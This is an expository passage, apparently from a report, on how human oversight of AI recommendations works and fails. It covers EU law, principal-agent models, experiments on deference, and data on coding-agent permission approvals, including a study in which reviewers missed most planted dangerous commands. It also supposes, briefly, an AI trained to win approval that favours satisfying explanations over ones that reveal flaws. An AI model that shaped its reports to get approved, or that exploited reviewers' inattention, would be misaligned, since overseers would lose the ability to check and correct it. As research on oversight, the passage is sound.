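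A higher override rate isn't reliable evidence of control either. If Beth reversed 5 per cent of recommendations at random, she would look more engaged, but her payoff would fall from 0.13 to 0.11 because most of the recommendations she reversed would have been right.

### When a score is a decision in law

European judges have had to decide how much influence a recommendation needs before the law treats it as a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, a law authorizes it, or she has explicitly consented. Even then, there must be safeguards, including the right to have a human intervene and to contest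 the decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A bank could seemingly avoid this rule by letting software score every loan applicant, having an employee sign each refusal and claiming that a person had decided. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in the SCHUFA case in December 2023. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the case as the court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

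SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sends the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

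The CJEU (2023) rejected that defence. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused loans to consumers with low scores in almost all cases, and the CJEU concluded that the score played "a determining role".

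The CJEU's reasoning was partly practical. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would escape the rules, and OQ could not require it to explain the logic behind her score. The bank couldn't explain it either, because it generally doesn't have that information. The court saw a risk that companies would get around Article 22 by splitting a decision between two parties.

The Court treated the score as the decision, and since software alone produced the score, the condition that the process be fully automated was easy to meet. The Court did not rule that the bank employee's involvement was a sham, or decide how much work a human reviewer must do before her own decision stops being automated.

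Suppose the maintainer's numbers described loans, with 40 per cent of applicants able to repay. A loan officer who knows only the score refuses every applicant below 0.43 and lends to everyone above it. On the Court's reasoning, the score would very likely count as the decision, even though she signs each letter. The same would be true of an unbiased score with a cutoff of 0.6, because the Court's test concerns how strongly the lender draws on the score, regardless of how good the score is.

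The finding about low scores would not by itself prove that the score influenced decisions. A bank that refused everybody would refuse all the low scorers too, without considering the score. We would also need to know that people with better scores often got loans.

The CJEU described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that applies whether or not the person concerned invokes it, so if SCHUFA's scoring counts as an automated decision, SCHUFA would need one of the exceptions. The Court left it to the German judges to determine whether a German law on scoring provides one. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that on the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner pointed out the ruling's relevance to AI systems, which, like credit agencies, often prepare decisions that others make.

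The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a wider simplification of EU digital law, and the campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft circulated among member states in March 2026 appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has agreed its own. The existing Article 22 applies until the two sides agree on a new text.

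### The right to override

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically, and disregard, override or reverse that output.

These requirements concern what an overseer can do, whereas the CJEU looked at what lenders actually did. Beth, the maintainer who knowingly follows a system with a bias of 1, would meet most of them if code review counted as high-risk. She understands the system's bias, she isn't relying on it out of habit, and she can reject any change with one click. But the system still determines every outcome, because she has no information that would tell her when to override it.

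Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) set a stricter standard in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, which proposes a framework for research that people and AI systems do together. They consider approval substantive only if the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely override or escalate the recommendation. Otherwise, they argue, the checkpoint risks becoming "ceremonial", and the approver may have to answer for results she couldn't meaningfully control. They add that explanations and confidence scores alone don't make oversight substantive.

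Beth can override the system but has no evidence to inspect, so her approval would fail this standard. Anna's approval would fail it too if she had only the system's good record to go on, even though her decisions are as good as the system can make them. Like the CJEU's test, the standard concerns who controls a decision, not whether the decision is good. Zheng and colleagues propose the standard as a principle for designing workflows and have not tested whether teams that meet it make better decisions.

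No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, the law firm Cooley reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already covers. Neither law covers every decision that people make on a machine's advice, and decisions about a city's reserve or a software project's code would ordinarily fall outside both Article 14 and Article 22.

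## How real authority moves to the better-informed party

The finance officer's system had the right reserve figure from the start, and she had no way to find it out. Most overseers could learn more than they do. A maintainer can run tests, read the code or ask a colleague, but each takes time she could spend on something else. Aghion and Tirole's 1997 model centers on this choice. Its principal and agent both start out uninformed, and each decides how much effort to put into learning the facts.

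### When both sides have to look

Suppose the software has a fault with many possible fixes, which look alike to anyone who hasn't studied them. A few would do so much damage that leaving the fault alone is better than picking a fix at random. The best fix for the maintainer is worth B to her. A different fix is best for the agent, a programmer who reports to her, and is worth V to him, perhaps because it lets him learn a new tool.

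The maintainer's effort, E, is the probability that she learns what every fix is worth, and the programmer's effort, e, is the probability that he does. Effort costs her g(E) and him c(e), and each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. If she knows the facts, she picks her own favourite, whatever he proposes. If only he knows, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because it benefits her on average and a fix she chose without the facts would probably be worse than none. If neither knows, no fix is made.

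His favourite brings her a fraction α of B on average, and hers brings him a fraction β of V. Aghion and Tirole call α and β the congruence parameters. The payoffs are

her payoff = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

his payoff = E·β·V + (1 − E)·e·V − c(e)

The probability that the agent knows the facts and the principal doesn't is (1 − E)·e. In those cases the principal still has formal authority, but the agent has real authority.

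If the maintainer looks a little harder, she gains B in the extra cases where she learns the facts. But she would have got something in those cases anyway, because the programmer would have known the answer with probability e and his proposal would have brought her αB. Her best effort is the point where the difference just covers the cost of looking harder:

(1 − αe)·B = g′(E)

The left side shrinks as e grows, so she looks less when the programmer knows the facts more often. A rise in α has the same effect. The programmer's condition is (1 − E)·V = c′(e), so he works harder when she is less likely to overrule him.

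### An AI that is already informed

Now put an AI system in the programmer's place and fix its probability of being informed, on the assumption that this depends on how good the system is and not on who has the right to decide. Let B be 1, α be 0.8 and the cost of effort be E²/2. The maintainer's best effort is then simply

E = 1 − 0.8e

To work out how often she overrules the system, suppose also that its favourite fix matches hers in 80 per cent of cases and is worth nothing to her in the rest.

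| | AI informed 50 per cent of the time | AI informed 95 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Her effort | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Faults where she settles the fix | 60 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Faults where the AI settles the fix | 20 per cent | 72 per cent |
| Faults left alone | 20 per cent | 4 per cent |
| AI proposals she overrules | 12 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Approved fixes worth nothing to her, as a share of all faults | 4 per cent | 14 per cent |
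| Her payoff | 0.58 | 0.79 |

Her formal authority and the AI's aims are the same in both columns. The AI settles more than three times as many decisions only because it knows more and she looks less in response. Her payoff rises by more than a third, because she saves effort and far fewer faults go unrepaired.

She does need to be right about α. Suppose an update changes the system so that its favourite fix now brings her only 0.3 on average, and she keeps looking as hard as she did before. Her payoff would be 0.48 with the AI that knows the facts half the time and 0.43 with the one that knows them 95 per cent of the time. So a better-informed AI, which helps her when it shares most of her aims, would hurt her if its aims shifted without her noticing. She would also be less likely to notice the shift, because she would understand only 24 per cent of the better-informed AI's proposals well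 enough to judge them, compared with 60 per cent of the other's.

The model assumes that she investigates at the same time as the agent. Aghion and Tirole also consider a principal who starts only once a proposal arrives, which is how most code review works. By then she knows that the agent is informed, so her effort no longer depends on e. It is 1 − α, or 0.2, whether the AI makes proposals for half of all faults or for nearly all of them. In either case, she would approve 80 per cent of its proposals unexamined. She would check less if she trusted each proposal more. If α rose to 0.95, her effort would fall to 0.05.

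An uninformed principal can sometimes use her formal authority to rule out a bad project. In one of Aghion and Tirole's examples, one of three serious projects would cost her money, and the agent can prove which one it is. She can refuse to approve anything until he does, though she would still be approving his choice between the other two. This works only with hard (verifiable) information, because otherwise she has only his word for which project to avoid.

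### Overload, urgency and other causes

Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that give a subordinate real authority even though his superior keeps the right to decide. One is overload. If the maintainer looks after ten parts of the project and her cost depends on her total effort, she puts an effort of 0.06 into each part instead of the 0.6 she would put into a single one. An AI that knows the facts half the time then settles 47 per cent of the faults instead of 20 per cent.

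Aghion and Tirole argue that a firm should always overload its managers somewhat, adding subordinates past the point where the next one is worth the attention he takes. Subordinates have more reason to show initiative when their managers have no time to interfere. A manager could get the same result by promising to spend less time on oversight, but nobody would believe the promise. Overload has no such benefit with an AI whose knowledge doesn't depend on how often people overrule it, so the organization should stop adding systems when the next one isn't worth the attention it takes.

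Organizations may not have much control over this, because AI also increases how much people must review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI-assisted development. Even if better screening halves its error rate, the agency approves 50% more harmful applications than before.

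Urgency also shifts real authority to the better-informed party. Suppose the programmer, or an AI, has proposed a fix that will be useful only until the next release. Each day the maintainer spends studying it, she loses the 0.8 units of benefit that the unexamined fix would have brought. In return, she has a 10 per cent chance of learning which fix is best, which would bring an extra 0.2 units for each remaining day. With 30 days left, the expected gain from a day of study is 0.1 × 0.2 × 30, or 0.6, so she does better to approve the proposal immediately. With 60 days left, the expected gain is 1.2, and she studies the proposal for up to 20 days before giving up.

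Aghion and Tirole mention lenient rules in their abstract but don't devote a section to them. The closest case in the paper is contingent delegation, in which the agent can start without approval and the principal can stop him later, at some loss to herself. She then overrules him only when his decision would harm her more than reversing it would. A project works like this if it lets an AI agent merge its own changes and somebody can revert them. The AI's choice would stand whenever it harmed the maintainer less than reverting it would.

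A superior may also build a reputation for overruling people only when it matters. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, because she knows of a better option and gives it up to encourage the next subordinate to work. She no longer has that reason if the subordinate is an AI whose effort doesn't respond to her reputation.

Having several superiors can also weaken oversight, because each leaves the work to the others. Suppose two maintainers share the benefit of a good fix equally, and the AI again knows the facts half the time. Each then puts in an effort of only 0.23. The probability that at least one understands the fix is 0.41, compared with 0.6 for a maintainer working alone, and the AI settles 30 per cent of the faults. The result reverses if a little checking is easy but a lot is very hard, in which case two people check more between them than one does. Superiors who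 disagree may also check more carefully, since neither trusts the other to veto the right things, though a clever subordinate can play them off against each other.

Better measurement of results also shifts real authority to the agent, though it seems to be a form of control. An agent whose pay depends on profit finds more projects worth proposing, so the principal investigates less. Aghion and Tirole use this to explain why General Electric's head office in the 1980s largely left its mature businesses alone, with strict budgets and bonuses, but was closely involved in fields such as aerospace and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure. Tests play a comparable part for coding systems. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers who oversee coding agents sometimes assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

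Real authority is hard to measure from outside. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often a superior overrules her subordinates, but they warn that a subordinate who expects a refusal won't make the proposal. They also suggest finding out whom a decision benefits and whom people try to win over. If sellers began writing their product pages mainly for AI assistants, that would be better evidence of who makes purchasing decisions than any record of who placed the orders.

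### Whether an AI needs the last word

So far the maintainer has kept her formal authority. Aghion and Tirole's main argument for giving it up is that an agent works harder to learn the facts if nobody can overrule him.

A small example shows how this can help. Suppose the programmer and the maintainer each value their favourite fix at 1, both congruence parameters are 0.8, and effort reduces each one's payoff by the square of that effort. If she has the right to decide, he learns the facts 31 per cent of the time and her payoff is 0.391. If she hands the right to him, he learns them 37.5 per cent of the time and her payoff rises to 0.398. This small gain comes entirely from his extra effort, because her payoff would have fallen to 0.368 if he had worked no harder than before.

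An AI whose knowledge is fixed offers no such gain. For any given effort on her part, keeping the right to decide is better for her than giving it up by

E·e·(1 − α)·B

The value to the decision-maker of keeping formal authority is the probability that she and the AI both know the facts, multiplied by what she loses when the AI gets its way. This value is never negative, so she has no reason to give up formal authority, but it can become very small. Once her effort has adjusted, it is 0.055 when the AI knows the facts half the time and 0.028 when it knows them 95 per cent of the time. *AI as Strategist* similarly concludes that, for strategy in firms, an AI needs less formal authority in the fields where its analysis is strongest.

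Dessein's finance officer did have a reason to hand over the decision, because otherwise she would adjust the system's figures downward and it would respond with vaguer ones. The maintainer can't make that kind of adjustment, because she either knows all the facts or knows too little to change the proposal. The AI therefore has nothing to gain from being vague. Which model fits better depends on whether a half-informed overseer can improve a recommendation by adjusting it, which is easy with a budget figure and difficult with several hundred lines of code.

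Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) support the assumption that an AI's knowledge is fixed. They write in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* that AIs have no significant effort costs beyond the fixed costs of developing them. This is less true of systems that run long searches, because each search costs money. But whoever sets the search budget controls how much the system finds out, and can do so without giving it the right to decide. The developer might still need an incentive, because a company would have less reason to improve a product if customers overruled it so often that they stopped paying for its better version.

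Aghion and Tirole also argue for delegation because it makes a job more attractive. Employers let people choose their own clothes and hairstyles because these choices matter a great deal to the employee and very little to the firm, and a firm that dictated them would have to pay higher wages. This argument doesn't apply to an AI system, which doesn't need to be persuaded to take the job.

In the model, an agent may have background knowledge that would make it easier for the principal to investigate. He gets βV if she becomes informed and eV on average if she doesn't, where e is the probability that he is informed, so he shares this knowledge only if β is greater than e. With β at 0.8, an agent who is informed half the time wants her to know more, while one who is informed 95 per cent of the time would rather she didn't. An agent who no longer had to answer to her would always gain from her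 knowing more, because he would use her ideas only when he had none of his own.

This matters for an AI only if the AI responds to its own stake in the outcome. The language models in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' experiment mostly reported the information they had, whether or not doing so served them. But a developer that trained a system to get its proposals approved might unintentionally produce the same pattern, because the training would favour explanations that satisfied the reader over those that helped her find problems.

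### How people respond when the AI decides

Athey and colleagues turn the model around to study the human who works alongside an AI. An organization has an employee with preferences of his own and an AI that, when it knows the facts, picks what is best for the organization. It can give either of them the final decision. The other one then serves as an adviser, whose proposal goes through if the decision-maker doesn't know the facts. As before, let e be the AI's probability of being informed. The employee's effort, h, satisfies

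(1 − βe)·V = c′(h) if he has the final decision

(1 − e)·V = c′(h) if the AI has it

Since β is at most 1, he never works harder when the AI decides. Athey and colleagues describe a temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". If V is 1, β is 0.8 and effort costs h²/2, handing the decision to an AI that is informed half the time reduces his effort from 0.6 to 0.5. With an AI informed 95 per cent of the time, his effort falls from 0.24 to 0.05. He works less as the AI improves even if he keeps the decision, because he can fall back on its proposal when he finds nothing himself.

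An organization can therefore be worse off with an AI than without one. In this example, the employee always learns the facts if there is no AI, and his choice is worth 0.8 to the organization. With an AI that knows the facts half the time, the organization's payoff falls to 0.70 if the AI decides and to 0.68 if the employee does. If the AI has the final decision, it must know the facts at least 75 per cent of the time for the payoff to return to 0.8.

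Athey and colleagues conclude that an organization may prefer a less reliable AI than the best available, to keep its employees working. If the employee makes the final decision, it may even prefer a biased one. An AI that would pick something he dislikes gives him a reason to learn the facts himself, so that he never has to use its proposal. They call this antagonistic AI, and Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI*, a summary for general readers, describes it as perhaps the least intuitive of the types they distinguish. These results hold only if the employee's effort responds strongly to the choice of AI. If it hardly responds, or if his preferences are far enough from the organization's, a better AI is always an improvement.

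The organization could instead pay people to check, but the pay required rises as the AI improves. Suppose a reviewer earns a bonus for each correct output and cannot be fined for wrong ones. Checking costs her the equivalent of $1 and catches half of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, checking raises her chance of a bonus by five percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $20. If the AI is wrong 1 per cent of the time, checking raises her chance by only half a point, so the bonus must be at least $200. The organization would pay that for nearly every output, including those that were right without checking. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. The paper builds on work by Hamsa Bastani and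 Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply with an AI's reliability, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

A reviewer may even accept an AI's answer when she believes she could do better. In the model in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), she accepts the answer if the AI's chance of being right is below her own by no more than a certain margin. That margin is the value she places on the effort she would save, divided by the sum of her reward for being right and her penalty for being wrong. If she gains $1 for a right answer, loses $1 for a wrong one and values the effort at 20 cents, she will accept an AI that is up to ten percentage points less accurate than she is.

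### Choosing whether to check

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, put these choices into one model. An employee can do a task herself, pass it to an AI and submit the result unread, or pass it to the AI and check. The institution she works for sees only whether the task succeeded. Let d be the probability that she passes the task on and s the effort she puts into checking. The probability of success is

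p = (1 − d)·p_w + d·p_a + d·(1 − p_a)·φ(s)·p_w

Here p_w is her own success rate, p_a is the AI's, and φ(s) is the probability that her checking finds an error if there is one. The three terms cover the tasks she does herself, the tasks the AI gets right, and the tasks the AI gets wrong but she catches and redoes successfully. Checking has diminishing returns, and without effort she finds no errors.

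To illustrate the model, Huang and colleagues set an employee's success rate at 75 per cent and the AI's at 65 per cent. The employee gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the institution gains 14 and loses 12 and counts 0.3 of her effort as its own. The AI is free. Checking with effort s, between 0 and 1, lowers her payoff by s and finds errors with probability 1 − 1/(1 + 2as), where a is her checking ability. At full effort, an employee with an ability of 0.1 finds 17 per cent of errors, and one with an ability of 0.8 finds 62 per cent. Doing a task by hand lowers her payoff by between 0 and 5, depending on how efficient she is. An employee counts as qualified if the institution's payoff from her work is at least 6.4.

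Because her payoff is proportional to d, she passes on either all of her tasks or none, and she can switch abruptly between the two. For example, two employees might both check badly, with an ability of 0.1, while a task done by hand costs one of them 1.35 and the other 1.45. By passing a task on unread, an employee saves that cost but gives up ten percentage points of success, which are worth 1.4 to her. So the quicker one does her own work, and the institution's payoff is 7.1. The slower one submits whatever the AI produces, and the institution's payoff is 4.9.

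A small difference in checking ability can also change what an employee does, but in this model it doesn't move her from doing the work herself to delegating without checking. An employee whose cost of working by hand is 1 does everything herself until her checking ability reaches about 0.35. Just above that level, she passes everything to the AI and checks with an effort of 0.75. Her success rate falls from 75 to 74 per cent, and the institution's payoff falls from 7.2 to 7.0. The payoff doesn't recover until her ability reaches about 0.39. She still prefers delegating because it saves her effort, to which the institution gives little weight.

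A better AI can do the institution more harm. The table compares two employees, whose tasks each cost 1 to do by hand, as the AI's success rate rises.

| AI's success rate | Weak checker (ability 0.1) | Institution's payoff | Strong checker (ability 0.8) | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 per cent | Does the work herself, 75 per cent succeed | 7.2 | Checks with effort 0.82, 80 per cent succeed | 8.5 |
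| 70 per cent | Submits AI output unread, 70 per cent succeed | 6.2 | Checks with effort 0.71, 82 per cent succeed | 9.0 |
| 75 per cent | Submits AI output unread, 75 per cent succeed | 7.5 | Checks with effort 0.59, 84 per cent succeed | 9.7 |

When the AI's success rate rises from 65 to 70 per cent, the weak checker stops doing her own work and drops below the institution's standard. For any AI success rate between about 68 and 74 per cent, the institution is worse off with her than it was before. The strong checker also checks less as the AI improves, as Aghion and Tirole's principal does, but with her the institution gains from every improvement. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models a similar switch, in which people abruptly reduce their effort once an AI's reliability passes a threshold, and productivity declines.

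In Huang and colleagues' basic model, employees delegate to the institution's detriment because what the institution loses from a mistake differs from what they lose. This happens even though nobody misjudges the AI. The weak checker knows that it is right less often than she is, and it has no aims that conflict with hers or the institution's. When Huang and colleagues let employees overestimate the AI, more of them delegate to the institution's detriment. A tight limit on employees' time has the same effect because it prevents some from doing their own work.

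One remedy is to pay employees directly for the effort they put into checking, which widens the range of people who check, provided that the institution can observe that effort. Raising the reward for success has mixed results. An employee below the standard can usually reach it more cheaply through training in checking than through training in the work itself, assuming both kinds of training cost the same per unit of improvement.

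The figures are illustrative, and Huang and colleagues don't claim to have tested the model, but they show how to fit it to data on one clinician who read chest X-rays with and without an AI. Over 38 cases, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 45 per cent of cases alone and in 39 per cent with the AI's help. The AI alone matched them in 37 per cent. The basic model assumes that someone who checks an AI's work never mistakes a right answer for a wrong one, so Huang and colleagues had to leave out the cases in which the clinician appeared to overrule an AI that was right, which made up 4.9 per cent of the total.

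## What people do when they oversee AI advice

The models predict that an overseer with no information of her own will follow an adviser whose bias is modest, and that one who could investigate will do so less as the adviser improves. Real people can depart from these predictions by deferring too much, following advice when their own judgement would have served them better, or too little, keeping a decision that the adviser would have made better for them.

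### Keeping a decision it would pay to give away

Economists first tested the choice between delegation and communication with people in both roles. Lai and Lim (2012), in *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, used two games. In one, principals would do worse by delegating than by keeping the decision, even if the agent's message carried no information. They almost always kept the decision, and the agents told them the truth. In the other, theory predicted that messages would carry no information, so principals stood to gain by delegating. They delegated more often than not, but a fair number still kept the decision.

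Keeping control was more reasonable than it looks, because the agents in the second game did pass on some information. Lai and Lim conclude that the principals who kept control expected agents to be less than fully strategic, and the agents' behaviour matched that expectation. The result is therefore better evidence against the theory's assumptions about advisers than against the principals' judgement.

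In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) found a reluctance to delegate that is harder to justify. They turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a card game for 504 subjects, mostly students in Zurich. In each of ten rounds, a principal and an agent saw 36 cards. One lay face up and paid each of them 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one paid the principal the most, another paid the agent the most, and the rest paid nothing. Each player chose how much to spend on searching, which set the probability of learning what every card paid. The player without the final say could then recommend a card.

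After the search, people behaved almost exactly as the model predicts. Principals who knew what the cards paid chose their own favourite every time. Those who didn't know followed the agent's recommendation in 94 per cent of cases. This was the right choice because a card picked at random would probably have paid nothing.

Principals did much worse at choosing who should have the final say. Each player earned 40 points from their own favourite option. When the agent's favourite paid the principal only 20, her best choice was to keep the decision, and principals delegated in about 15 per cent of cases. When it paid her 35, her best choice was always to delegate, because the agent would search harder if he had the final say. Principals delegated in only 35.5 per cent of cases in one version of this game and 42.7 per cent in another. Those who delegated earned 30 and 45 per cent more, respectively,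 than those who kept the decision.

Principals chose whether to delegate, so those who did and those who kept control may have differed in other ways. But Fehr and colleagues also asked each principal how hard she expected the agent to search. Given these expectations, 68 per cent of those who kept control in the first version, and 92 per cent in the second, would have earned more by delegating and then searching sensibly. Practice helped only a little. In a longer, 50-round game with a larger gain from delegating, principals delegated 56.5 per cent of the time in the second half.

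Fehr and colleagues trace part of the reluctance to delegate to a dislike of being overruled. A principal who had delegated could learn what every card paid and still have to accept the agent's preferred card. She earned the same as if she had learned nothing, but she was less likely to delegate in the next round, which is a clear case of too little deference.

It is less clear how far the experiment carries over to AI, because the gain from delegating came from the agent's extra effort, which an AI system generally doesn't offer. But the experiment suggests how people might behave when an AI makes the final decision. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the players without the final say didn't search at all, even though a little searching cost almost nothing. Athey and colleagues' model predicts that employees will work less when an AI decides, and these subjects cut back further than that kind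 of model predicts.

#### When the adviser's interests sometimes conflict

*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports an experiment that gave the principal more options. In Amsterdam, 466 subjects took the role of manager (the principal) or worker. The choice was among projects A, B and C, and only the worker knew which of four possible states was the true one. In three of the states, the same project was best for both. In the fourth, their interests conflicted. Project A gave the manager 120 points and the worker 10, C gave the manager 10 and the worker 120, and B gave each of them 80. The manager could ask for advice or let the worker choose, and in most rounds she could also forbid some of the projects.

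The table shows the managers' choices alongside the points they could expect if they ignored the worker and always picked A, and if they let a purely selfish worker choose freely.

| Chance of conflict | Expected points, always picking A | Expected points, worker decides freely | Kept the decision when they could restrict the worker | Kept the decision when they couldn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 50 | 73 | 63 per cent | not tested |
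| 40 per cent | 64 | 60 | 65 per cent | 85 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 83 | 43 | 71 per cent | 94 per cent |

Managers kept the decision most of the time, which wasn't obviously a mistake. Workers almost always told the truth when interests coincided, so asking them was useful. In earlier rounds, when the experimenters chose whether managers delegated or received advice, managers earned more with advice if the chance of conflict was 40 per cent, and about the same otherwise. Managers who earned more by delegating in those rounds were more likely to delegate later.

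The managers seemed reluctant to delegate, but they also trusted their workers' advice too much. When interests conflicted, only 2 to 12 per cent of workers admitted it or declined to advise. The others mostly claimed that B or C was best. At a 60 per cent chance of conflict, managers who listened to their workers earned less than they would have by always picking A.

### Expecting an AI to choose as people would

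An overseer who delegates to an AI has to predict how it will behave, and people seem to do this badly. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked subjects to make choices about risk, waiting for money and sharing with others, and to play simple games. The subjects then predicted what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user in the same problems, and earned a bonus if they came close.

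In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. Individuals' predictions also leaned towards their own choices, so a cautious person would tend to expect a cautious AI. He and colleagues found no evidence that experience with AI reduced this tendency or made the predictions more accurate. People projected their own tastes onto other humans about as strongly, but predicted other humans' choices far better.

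He and colleagues didn't let anybody delegate, but they used a model to work out what such beliefs would lead to. The finance officer's numbers illustrate this. Suppose again that she knows the right reserve is between 0.2 and 0.4, so she should delegate only if the system's bias is below 0.058. The bias is 0.1, but she expects it to be 0.05 because she thinks the system chooses much as people do. She therefore delegates, and her loss is 0.01 instead of the 0.0033 she could expect by deciding herself.

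If the system's bias had been 0.14, she would have expected 0.07, kept the decision and lost only 0.0033. An update that reduced the bias to 0.1 would therefore have tripled her loss by persuading her to delegate. He and colleagues prove that improving an AI's alignment can cause this kind of harm to people who underestimate its bias. They also show that people with unusual tastes can be better off than others, because they are less likely to mistake the AI's preferences for their own.

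The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence of too much deference. It also tested a single model that is now long outdated, and He and colleagues accept that newer models may come closer to what people expect. They think the tendency to project one's own tastes will last longer, because people with different tastes can't all be right if each expects the model's answer to reflect their own tastes.

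### Experts with information of their own

A radiologist who reads a scan alongside an AI knows things the AI doesn't, such as the patient's history, so with its help she should be able to do better than either could alone. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this by varying whether professional radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical background. Seeing the background improved their diagnoses, but seeing the predictions did not consistently do so, even though the AI was good at the task.

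Agarwal and colleagues found two errors behind this. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent when both came largely from the same image. Suppose a disease has a 50 per cent chance of being present before anyone reads the image, and the radiologist and the AI each put it at 70 per cent afterwards. If their readings were independent, together they would justify 84 per cent. If both rest entirely on the same shadow, the right figure is still 70, and a radiologist who raises hers to 84 has counted the same evidence twice.

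An expert can undervalue the AI's advice when it disagrees with her and overvalue it when it agrees, so an override rate would combine two different errors into one misleading figure. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless somebody can correct the errors, it is usually best to give each case to either the radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help. Their reason for delegating some cases differs from Dessein's, because here the advice is informative and the expert misuses it.

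### What users of coding agents approve

Coding agents provide the largest body of data on oversight outside the laboratory, though most of it comes from the companies that sell them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent.

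Many users had also set the agent to ask for approval less often. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without an approval prompt, and many of those rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

Users approved nearly all commands, which could be correct, since most commands are probably safe. But they rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for approval. A user can compare a plan in ordinary language with what she wants, while judging a shell command takes technical knowledge and often some knowledge of the system it runs on. Rejecting a plan may also just mean asking for a better one. Even so, the difference resembles the behaviour of the principals in Zurich, who used their authority whenever they knew enough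 to do so.

#### What changes with experience

In February 2026, Anthropic published a separate study of agents' autonomy that drew on millions of interactions, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving each action about 20 per cent of the time, while users with 750 sessions or more did so more than 40 per cent of the time. Over the same range of experience, the rate at which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent.

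These users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That could be sensible, because it lets them choose what to check instead of checking whatever the agent asks about. The figures don't show whether the interruptions came at the right moments. People who disliked the product probably left long before their 750th session, so the experienced users are a selected group. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reprinted by The Greek Courier, adds that manual approval was the default, so part of the rise may reflect users adjusting a setting to their taste.

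Anthropic concluded from this study that users give the agent less latitude than it can handle. The company would benefit if people deferred more. Its later research on permission prompts found that people deferred too much.

### A dangerous command among the routine ones

An approval rate is a poor measure of how well people oversee AI advice unless somebody also knows which recommendations were bad. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, therefore judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do so.

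Anthropic measured that ability directly. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then ran the same commands through its classifier, a separate model that reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as risky.

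| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89 per cent. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed. If every command had needed approval from both, the combined catch rate would have been 89.6 per cent, so human review would have added almost nothing in this setting.

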